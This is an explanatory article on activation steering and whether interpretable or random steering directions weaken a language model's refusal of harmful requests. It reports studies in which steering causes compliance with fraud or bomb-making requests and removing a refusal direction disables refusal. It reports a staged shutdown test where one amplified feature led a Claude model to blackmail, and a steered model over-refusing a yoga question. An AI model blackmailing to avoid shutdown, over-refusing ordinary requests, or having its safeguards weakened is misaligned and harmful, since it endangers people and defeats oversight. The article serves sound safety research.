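# Whether interpretable steering directions leave a language model's safety behaviour intact

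## How steering works and how its effect on safety is measured

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. The operator chooses a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers and adds it to the model's intermediate results, which shifts the output, say towards another language or a more flattering tone. The model's weights, the parameters learned in training, don't change, so steering takes little compute. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) needed less than five minutes on one graphics processor to compute a steering vector, compared with ten minutes on two processors to fine-tune (further train) the same model. Steering also has a reputation for precision, because many directions have readable labels, and it is natural to expect a direction labelled "Portuguese" to produce more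 Portuguese and change nothing else.

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and those refusals depend on the same internal numbers that steering alters. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) reported that steering along directions with harmless meanings can weaken refusal. Judging such a result requires knowing where in the model the steering vector was added, where it came from, and how the researchers counted refusals.

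### The residual stream and the steering step

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token over and over. For each token it maintains a running vector, thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. The vector starts out as a stored embedding of the token. Each layer then computes two corrections and adds them: an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. For token $i$ at layer $l$, leaving out details such as normalisation,

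$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a vector, called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Since the layers work by addition, an outsider can add something too. With $h$ for an activation, $v$ for the steering vector and $\alpha$ for the steering strength, the whole intervention is

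$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Every later layer computes its corrections from the altered sum. The formula leaves three things open: the layer, the tokens and the strength.

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by steering at every layer of Llama 2 Chat, a family of open-weight models from Meta, and finding where the answers changed most. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and usually 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Korznikov and colleagues instead fixed three depths in advance (a third, half and two thirds of the way through the model) and used the middle one by default.

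Studies differ in which tokens they steer. Panickssery and colleagues add the vector only after the user's prompt, so it does not affect how the model processes the request. Korznikov and colleagues steer both the prompt and the response, except for special tokens such as the marker that opens a user's turn, because excluding these made the text more coherent. Their vector therefore also changes the activations of the harmful request, so the two set-ups are not strictly comparable. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) say in one place that the vector is added to the prompt tokens and in another that it is added to the tokens after the prompt.

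Korznikov and colleagues scale $v$ to length 1 and set the strength to $\alpha = c\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average length (norm) of the activations at that layer and $c$ is a relative strength between 0.25 and 2. Suppose the average norm is 10 and $c$ is 0.75. Then $\alpha = 7.5$, and the operator adds the same vector of length 7.5 to the activation of every token. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so adding this vector lengthens a typical activation from 10 to $\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$ and turns it by about 37 degrees. If a token's activation has length 5, the added vector is longer than the activation itself. Despite the size of this change, Korznikov and colleagues found that at $c = 0.75$ the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

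Panickssery and colleagues and Li and colleagues multiply a vector of averaged differences by a plain number, such as 1 or −1.5, instead of expressing strength as a fraction of the activation norm. Readers cannot compare a multiplier of 1.5 in one study with a relative strength of 0.75 in another without knowing the lengths of the vectors and activations.

Even within a single study, steering strength alone does not determine the outcome. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a fixed vector does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. If one prompt produces an activation with a component of −3 along $v$ and another produces +3, adding 7.5 leaves them at 4.5 and 10.5.

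### Directions from paired examples

One common source of steering vectors is a set of contrasting examples. Panickssery and colleagues take a multiple-choice question, append the answer letter that shows some trait, and record the activation at that letter. They then do the same with the opposite answer. One of their questions asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang; "yes" shows corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and "no" its absence. The contrastive vector for layer $L$ is the average difference over all pairs:

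$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \left[ a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-) \right].$$

Here $D$ is the set of examples, $p$ the question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ the two answers, and $a_L$ the activation. Because the question is identical within a pair, its content cancels. Averaging over hundreds of pairs then removes differences that vary from one pair to the next but keeps any difference that recurs in most pairs, whether or not the researcher intended it.

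The method generally shifts the model's answers in the intended direction, with exceptions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering. It rose to 0.83 when Panickssery and colleagues added the corrigibility vector and fell to 0.45 when they subtracted it. On the same kind of test, subtracting their vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding the vector also lowered it slightly, to 0.60. Large multipliers damaged the quality of free-form text, so the team limited the range.

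### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A contrastive vector requires someone to name the trait first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works the other way round: it produces a large dictionary of directions from the model's activations, and the names come afterwards. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few active units. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, who trained one with 16 million units on OpenAI's GPT-4, use this form:

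$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ turns the activation $x$ into one number per unit. TopK keeps the $k$ largest of these and sets the rest to zero, which leaves the sparse code $z$. The decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ rebuilds the activation from the code, and $b$ is a learned offset. Written out, the reconstruction is

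$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is column $j$ of the decoder. Each unit is an SAE feature. The number $z_j$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation, and the column $d_j$ is its direction. To steer with the feature, the operator puts $d_j$, scaled to length 1, in the place of $v$.

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, which doesn't measure how the model's output changes when someone adds a large multiple of $d_j$ to the activation at every token. The dictionary is also incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

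The labels come from another language model, because millions of features are too many to label by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline that does this. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B forty 32-token snippets with the activating tokens marked and asked for a short description of the pattern. They then scored each description by giving it to a language model with a mixture of texts and testing whether the model could pick out the ones that activate the feature. Goodfire, the interpretability company that released the SAE used in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, takes a similar approach. Its *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, about an earlier SAE, also attributes the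 labels to an automated pipeline.

A label of this kind summarises which texts activate the feature, which can differ from how the feature affects output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. They proposed an additional score that rates a label by the effect of intervening on the feature. This difference between input and output matters particularly for steering. In experiments on Google's Gemma 2 models, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features whose top associated words match the text that activates them from features whose top words match the text they cause the model to produce. Features that matched their effect on output steered the model far better, while those that matched only the input had little effect, even when they looked relevant to the concept.

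Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An older scoring method would still give the explanation "stop" a high score. A label such as "Portuguese" is therefore a machine-written hypothesis, usually tested against the texts that activate the feature and seldom against the effect of adding the feature.

### The refusal direction

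Researchers can apply the averaging trick to refusal itself. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the mean activations:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)},$$

with $\mu$ the mean over the harmful instructions and $\nu$ the mean over the harmless ones, at layer $l$ and at token position $i$ among the fixed tokens that follow the instruction. This gives one candidate per layer and position. The team kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate validation set while changing other behaviour least. That candidate is the refusal direction.

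"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports the effects of adding and removing a refusal direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, for example, a Gemma model refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction, by deleting each activation's component along it, made the models largely stop refusing harmful requests. General ability hardly changed. In the largest model from each of five families, scores on three standard tests moved by 1.5 points or less. The same models' scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

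Arditi and colleagues described their 2024 work as mainly an existence proof, and said the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal as such. Later work has complicated the picture. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and finds them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals closer to each other than to refusals that cite a missing capability. Steering along any of them nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, forming cones, that all control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak (a prompt written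 to get round its safeguards) suppresses the refusal.

The single direction $r$ is still useful as a reference for comparison. A researcher can compute the cosine similarity between $r$ and any steering vector, which is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Counting refusals

Most of the experiments on steering and safety use the same test set, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). It contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and disinformation, each paired with a benign request on the same topic. For example, a request to plan a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

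Each experiment produces thousands of answers, so another language model judges them. The choice of judge makes a large difference. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 prompts and responses. A simple string-matching rule agreed with the experts 56% of the time, compared with 90.7% for Llama 3 70B with a tailored prompt and 90.3% for GPT-4.

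Three rates come out of this procedure:

- The **compliance rate** is the share of responses to harmful requests that the judge marks as harmful, with no attack on the prompt. Korznikov and colleagues use it, and in their experiments it was 0% for every model before steering.
- The **attack success rate** is the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer under a stated condition. Li and colleagues report it for plain requests and for requests wrapped in either of two simple jailbreak templates.
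- The **false refusal rate** is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

The other two measures need to be read alongside the false refusal rate, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect attack success rate of zero. Chao and colleagues found that even with no added defence, Llama 2 refused more than 60% of their benign requests.

Strong steering can make a model's text incoherent, so the judge also needs a rule for scoring such text. Korznikov and colleagues instruct their judge, Qwen3-8B, to mark incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. A low compliance rate at high strength can therefore mean that the model refused or that its output became incoherent. Li and colleagues distinguish the two by giving their judge, GPT-4o-mini, a separate label for incomprehensible answers. Korznikov and colleagues also had people check 100 responses that their judge had marked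 as harmful, and the reviewers confirmed 94. They did not report how many harmful responses the judge missed, so their rates are best taken as lower bounds.

If a steered model's true rate of harmful answers were 5%, the rate measured on 100 requests would commonly be off by about two percentage points in either direction by chance. Small differences between two single vectors therefore mean little, and averages over hundreds of vectors are more reliable. Comparisons within one study are also safer than comparisons between studies, because studies differ in judge, token positions and steering strength.

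All three rates measure refusal, which is only one safety behaviour. A model could decline every harmful request in JailbreakBench and still deceive its users, flatter them, disclose private information or exceed its instructions when it acts on its own. Korznikov and colleagues define safety for their purposes as the binary choice between complying with a harmful request and rejecting it, and most of the evidence on steering measures only that choice. The evidence also comes mainly from open-weight models, because outside researchers can access their activations. Korznikov and colleagues tested models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion.

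## Why controlling an internal direction does not guarantee control of behaviour

An operator who adds a "Portuguese" vector knows exactly what has changed inside the model: every steered activation has moved by $\alpha v$. What the operator wants to know is how the model will now answer, including how it will answer a user who asks for help with fraud. The case against assuming that only the Portuguese changes has four premises:

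1. Steering fixes the change to the activation at one layer. The later layers compute the behaviour from the whole activation, old part and new part together.
2. That computation is nonlinear, so the effect of adding $v$ depends on the activation it meets, on the strength, and on any other vector the operator adds at the same time.
3. A feature's label usually describes the texts that activate the feature, which is a weak guide to everything that adding it will cause.
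4. Strong steering produces activations that ordinary text does not produce, and safety training shaped the model's behaviour only on ordinary text.

Knowing the vector and its label is therefore not enough to tell whether the model still refuses harmful requests. It may refuse almost every time, and only experiments can show how often it fails to.

### What a guarantee would require

Let $R(h)$ be the model's tendency to refuse, as a function of the activation $h$ of a single token at the steered layer, with everything else held fixed. For a smooth function, a Taylor expansion gives the effect of steering:

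$$R(h + \alpha v) = R(h) + \alpha\, \nabla R(h) \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\, v^{\top} H(h)\, v + \dots$$

The gradient $\nabla R(h)$ points in the direction in which refusal rises fastest from $h$. The matrix $H(h)$ of second derivatives measures how the gradient changes as the activation changes. If $R$ were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and $H$ would be zero. Checking once that $v$ is at right angles to the gradient would then prove that steering along $v$ does not change refusal for any prompt, at any strength.

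In a nonlinear network, the gradient of $R$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a steering vector can be orthogonal to it for one request and not for the next. At large $\alpha$, higher-order terms can also outweigh the first-order term. The refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues is a difference of averages over many prompts, so a steering vector with zero cosine similarity to it may still affect $R$ for a particular request.

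### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that models behave almost linearly in this respect is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which some features are approximately directions in activation space, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all of them are. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) quotes a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic that describes two further claims of the hypothesis. "Composition as addition" means that a model represents two features together by adding their vectors. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector represents more of the same feature.

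The weak version is enough to explain why steering toward Portuguese works. For steering to leave refusal unchanged, refusal and whatever it depends on must also be linear and lie at right angles to the Portuguese direction. In the idealised form of the hypothesis, logically independent concepts lie at right angles under a suitable measure of angle, so steering one should leave the others unchanged. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a small counterexample with three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. They cannot all be at right angles to each other, so moving one moves the others.

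Language models have the same problem in a milder form, because they represent many more features than they have dimensions, using overlapping directions. This is called superposition. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so adding a vector of length 7.5 shifts the activation by about 0.12 along another such direction. That is tiny compared with an activation of length 10, but the shift occurs along an enormous number of directions at once, and its effects may not cancel. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that contrastive vectors can also capture unintended differences that recur in their example pairs.

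### Hewitt's counterexamples

In November 2026, John Hewitt, a researcher at Columbia University, set out to break both of Olah's commitments in ordinary language models, with ordinary steering goals. He trained his steering vectors by gradient descent to make responses that show the desired behaviour more likely, with a penalty (a KL term) to discourage other changes to the model's output probabilities.

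In one experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction $v_1$ and four strengths $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_4$, such that adding each $\alpha_i v_1$ steers the model toward a different one of four tasks and not the other three. One task is to write with negative sentiment. For example, when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, the model should write something that a language-model judge rates as negative. Changing the multiplier from one learned strength to another switches the model to a different task, rather than making the text more or less gloomy, as it would if the multiplier only scaled intensity.

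His other experiment concerns sums. He learned vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ that each steer well toward a task of their own, while $v_1 + v_2$ steers toward an unrelated third task. For any measured behaviour $B$, the quantity

$$B(h + v_1 + v_2) - B(h + v_1) - B(h + v_2) + B(h)$$

is zero when $B$ is linear in the activation. Hewitt's pair shows that it can be large enough to replace both intended effects with something else.

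Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, so the experiments prove that such directions exist but not how common they are. He anticipates and rejects the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural and that averages of activations or SAE features would behave better. He sees nothing more natural about a mean of activations in a high-dimensional space, and notes that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving text quality. He invites critics to define naturalness formally, and accepts that some definition might avoid his counterexamples. Until someone produces one, the objection limits how far his result generalises but doesn't restore the guarantee, because a single counterexample refutes a universal claim.

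Safety tests need to cover different strengths and combinations of steering vectors, because a vector that leaves refusal intact at one strength may weaken it at another, and two vectors that each leave it intact alone may weaken it when applied together.

Vectors that were not designed to cause misbehaviour provide similar but weaker evidence. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took steering vectors for 950 concepts, made by four methods at five layers of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and used an SAE to break each one down into features. If a vector encoded its concept, the matching feature should have ranked near the top. It ranked in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. This may be because an SAE trained on ordinary activations is bad at decomposing steering vectors, rather than because the vectors fail to encode their concepts. Either way, an operator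 could not have used that decomposition to check what the vectors would do.

### How a vector at right angles to refusal can still weaken it

Normalisation is one simple source of nonlinearity. Many language models, including the Llama family, rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. Those steps therefore respond to a component's size relative to the whole activation rather than its absolute size.

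The following numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose a harmful request produces an activation of norm 10 with a component of 3 along the refusal direction. Suppose also that a later layer triggers a refusal when that component makes up at least 0.25 of the norm. Without steering the ratio is 0.30 and the model refuses. Now the operator adds a vector of length 7.5 at right angles to both the activation and the refusal direction. The refusal component is still exactly 3, but the norm has grown:

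$$\frac{3}{10} = 0.30 \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{3}{\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2}} = \frac{3}{12.5} = 0.24.$$

The ratio is now below the threshold, so the model complies, although the operator did not alter the refusal direction. Any vector of that length at right angles to both would have had the same effect, whether it was labelled "Portuguese" or had no label, because the calculation does not depend on the vector's meaning.

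Whether the model still refuses depends on the length of the added vector and on the request. In this example, refusal fails once the vector is longer than about 6.6, so a test at length 6 would have missed the problem. A request with a refusal component of 4 would still be refused at length 7.5, with a ratio of 0.32. As the vector gets longer, refusal fails first on requests that the model only just refuses without it.

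In a real model, refusal doesn't depend on a single threshold at one layer, and later layers can add to the refusal component again. Normalisation also shrinks every other component of the original activation by the same fifth, so the example doesn't explain why refusal should fail before grammar does. That would depend on how much each component can shrink before the behaviour it supports fails. The example shows only that steering at right angles to the refusal direction doesn't guarantee that refusal survives. Evidence from real models is needed to determine whether this kind of dilution accounts for the losses of refusal that researchers have measured.

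Relative size also matters in real steering. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) studies interventions on single neurons and measures the dose against a budget, defined as the norm of the residual stream divided by the norm of the vector the neuron adds. In that framework, coherent control is possible only if the dose that triggers the behaviour is smaller than the dose at which the output collapses.

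### Activations that training never covered

Safety training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses when real prompts produce certain activations. Steering at a relative strength of 0.75 turns a typical activation by about 37 degrees. The model may well still refuse after this change, but no training example required it to.

Strengthening a feature can make a model repeat a word instead of writing useful text about the feature's concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov steered a Gemma 2 model with a feature for "hair". Low strength had no effect. At the best strength, the model continued a sentence with a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it wrote "hair" over and over. A feature for "primary" had no useful range. At high strength, the model mostly repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

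Damage from steering is harder to detect at strengths that leave the text fluent than at strengths that make it collapse, because fluency is no evidence that less visible behaviour is intact. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* reports that steering vectors consistently degraded performance in its authors' own studies, often severely, and that many papers on steering either did not measure this degradation or measured it in ways that understate it.

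### Choosing features by their effect on output

Even at moderate strength, an operator still has to choose a feature, and the obvious guide is its label, which can mislead. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features in similar middle layers that both respond to the word "green" and favour green-related output words. (The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE.) Suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second left it unchanged. The second feature feeds later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hex value of green.

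Goel and colleagues then built ten groups of three to five look-alike features, only one of which affected the answer to a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Given only the texts that most strongly activate each feature, which labels are usually based on, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score to 0.446. Adding both those words and the later features that each feature connects to improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, and the team asks readers to treat such results like preliminary findings at a lab meeting.

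Arad and colleagues offer a cheaper test. They read off the 20 tokens that a feature's direction most favours when projected straight onto the model's vocabulary. The feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then take the best-placed token from the list, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

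$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{steered}} - P_{\mathrm{unsteered}}.$$

A high $S_{\mathrm{out}}$ means that amplifying the feature promotes the words its direction favours. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero, while the "hair" feature had scores of zero and 0.81. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the model and output scores in the last third, while features in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Korznikov and colleagues steer at the middle layer by default, but mostly in other models, so the pattern may not hold exactly there.

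Filtering features by output score improves steering. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features Arad and colleagues sampled, and the strictest threshold roughly doubled the number of on-topic tokens in the steered text. They report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but they compare their filtered features with scores another team had published. In their own runs, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 at both layers.

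A later paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), also concludes that activation statistics are a poor basis for selecting features, based on several steering methods and tasks. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features that hardly changed the output when amplified. In a 9-billion-parameter model, between 2.7% and 46% of the remaining features, depending on the layer, still did not respond to steering at any tested strength.

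The same distinction applies to a model's own neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows Program project, describes a neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so it is in effect a small steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by both what activates them and what they add to the output steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

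All of this makes a vector more likely to have its intended effect, but safety depends on its unintended effects, which the output score does little to measure. The score covers only a few expected words after a harmless prompt, so a feature could score perfectly and still weaken refusal. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues tested several features related to "desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a staged scenario in which an AI assistant facing shutdown has the means to blackmail the person responsible. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Amplifying one of the features led it to blackmail, and amplifying any of the others had no effect. The features had similar descriptions, but only the harmful one had later connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

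### The case for linear steering

Linear methods nevertheless work often enough that they should not be dismissed, and Hewitt himself says that additive steering works well. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o toward a direction for what it calls a misaligned persona increased misaligned behaviour, and steering away reduced it. One direction therefore gave some control over a broad, safety-relevant trait in a large commercial model. Anthropic's "persona vectors" can similarly steer traits such as sycophancy in open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, although The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors like sycophancy* reports that using them to counteract a trait after training made the models less capable.

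Internal edits can also be quite precise. A preprint on a method called DISCOVER describes 31 kinds of edit to the internal representations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, such as replacing the 3 in a sum with an 8. Techno-Science's *Researchers probe an AI’s brain and manipulate its response* reports that the answers changed as expected in 90.3% of cases on average. That is impressive control for well-defined tasks, but in nearly one case in ten the answer did not change as expected. This failure rate would be alarming for edits meant to control refusal, even though it would be tolerable for edits to tone.

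Some properties of a model's activations also suggest when steering will be reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that a contrastive vector works better when the activation differences it averages point in similar directions. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reviews research in which the log-probability of a concept with linear geometry rises linearly with steering strength. Steering has less clear effects on concepts with other geometries.

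*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into actions, proves a guarantee under strict conditions. If a linear function can read a quantity exactly from the model's representation, the average of that quantity never falls as steering strength increases along a suitable path. Real readings are inexact, and the paper leaves that case to future work. The theorem also covers only the quantity being steered, so a proof that steering keeps increasing a model's use of Portuguese would not limit how much its refusals change.

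Some researchers hope that better interpretability will eventually close this gap. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) argues that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind expressed doubts about an earlier Goodfire essay in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He worries that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because it may do something else in combination with other neurons. Hewitt's sums of vectors are a reason to take that worry seriously.

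### What could justify trust without a guarantee

Engineers rely on many components whose behaviour nobody has proved, because they have tested those components under the conditions of use. For a steering vector, the relevant evidence is how the model responds in tests to harmful requests when the vector is applied at the layer, tokens and strengths the operator intends to use, alongside any other vectors that will be active. Hewitt similarly concludes that researchers should expect complex effects from any intervention and concentrate on strong evaluations.

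The amount of testing should match the harm a failure could cause. If a steered model gives no harmful answers to 100 independent requests, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 clean results the limit falls to about 0.1%, provided that the test requests resemble the ones users will send. A 3% limit might be acceptable for a developer steering a model toward a friendlier tone in a low-risk product, but not for one whose model handles requests about malware or weapons. A direction's readable label should add very little confidence by itself, but mechanistic evidence, such as a map of the later features that a vector affects, can add more if it correctly predicts results on requests the researchers had not yet tried.

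## Experiments with random directions and sparse-autoencoder features

Korznikov and colleagues began with a feature labelled "Portuguese" in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Without steering, the model refused a harmful request. Adding the feature had the intended steering effect, but it also made the model comply with the request. To check whether this was a fluke, the team tested 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features and, as a control, 1,000 random directions with no meaning. On average, the random directions weakened refusal about as much as the features did.

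The team first posted the study in September 2025 and revised it in February 2026, with much lower figures that supersede the first set.

### Models, vectors and judge

The experiments with random directions covered chat versions of four open-weight model families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and Falcon3 and Falcon-H1 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The feature experiments were much narrower, since all 1,000 features came from one SAE that Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Korznikov and colleagues picked this SAE because Goodfire had built it for safe, interpretable control, which makes it a fair test of what steering with features is supposed to offer. Features from other SAEs or models might behave differently.

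The team drew the direction of each random vector uniformly from all directions in activation space. At a given layer and relative strength, random vectors and SAE directions move the activation by the same distance.

The models always chose the most probable next token, so a given model, vector and request produce the same answer every time. Any switch from refusal to compliance is due to the vector, not random sampling. However, the unsteered compliance rate of 0% is based on only 100 answers per model, while the steered rates are based on up to 100,000. Chat products usually pick tokens partly at random, and an unsteered model sampled 1,000 times per request might occasionally comply too. That baseline would show how far the effect of steering exceeds the model's ordinary variation.

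The judge, Qwen3-8B, followed fairly strict rules. It ignored disclaimers, marked general discussion of a harmful act as safe, and counted an answer to a coding request as harmful only if it contained code that would run. Human reviewers checked one flagged answer for each of 100 requests and confirmed that 94 were harmful, so at least 94 of the requests drew a harmful answer under some random vector. All 100 answers came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama under random steering, and the judge's precision has not been measured on answers steered by SAE features, some of which are in other languages. The verdict is also binary, so a clumsy scam email counts as much as detailed instructions for violence.

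### One request under many settings

The team began with a single request for bomb-making instructions and varied the model, layer, strength and type of vector. Each rate is an average over 1,000 vectors.

Steering with random vectors produced some harmful answers in every model family and at most of the strengths tested. Falcon3 7B's rate of harmful answers peaked at 3%, at a relative strength of 0.75. Above that, its text became incoherent, which the judge counts as safe, so the measured rate fell. The 8-billion-parameter Llama stayed coherent at higher strengths and reached 18% at a strength of 2.

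In Llama, random vectors did the most damage at layer 16 of 32, and steering late layers had much less effect. Korznikov and colleagues infer that the model forms its decision to refuse in the early and middle layers. This is plausible, but a vector added late has fewer layers left to act through, so late steering might have less effect regardless of where the decision forms.

On this one request, SAE features did worse than random vectors. The team reports that compliance was 1 to 4 percentage points higher with features at the same layer and strength. With features, the compliance rate was only 0.2% at a strength of 0.5 and 1% at 0.75, so the gap cannot have been larger than that at those strengths, and most of it must come from stronger steering. According to the team's MMLU tests, 0.75 is also about as far as Llama can be steered before its general ability suffers (the limit for Qwen2.5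 and Falcon3 is 0.5), so a careful developer would already avoid the strengths that produce a gap of several points.

### All 100 requests

For the main test, the team used steering strengths that leave general ability intact, which were 0.75 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. It tested 1,000 random vectors at the middle layer of each model and 1,000 SAE features at layer 19 of Llama. It applied each vector to all 100 JailbreakBench requests, producing 100,000 answers for each combination of model and vector type.

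Under random steering, Llama complied with 4.6% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5 with 3.8%. Llama's compliance rate was the same with sparse-autoencoder features. Llama's MMLU accuracy barely fell at this steering strength, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen little change.

However, MMLU can miss damage from steering, because the model only has to pick a letter and its average score can stay level while individual answers change in both directions. Refusal started at 100%, so any change could only lower it. The comparison therefore shows that a steered model can look competent and still be less safe, but not that refusal is more fragile than the model's other abilities.

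The failures were concentrated in certain kinds of request. Under random steering, Llama complied with 13% of requests in the fraud and deception category, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm. Each category has ten requests, so fraud and deception accounts for about 28% of failures. A developer who tested a vector only on economic harm would see almost no failures and might conclude that the vector was safe.

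The 4.6% is an average over both vectors and requests. An operator usually picks one feature and leaves it on, so the relevant rate is the one for that feature.

### How unevenly the failures fall on features

A feature "breaks" a request if the model complies with it while steered by that feature. Of the 1,000 features that Korznikov and colleagues tested, 817 broke at least one request and 353 broke five or more. The strongest, labelled "modal auxiliary verbs expressing possibility" (words like "could" and "might"), broke 35 of the 100 requests. Other features near the top had similarly innocuous labels, such as "providing a list of options" and "brand identity".

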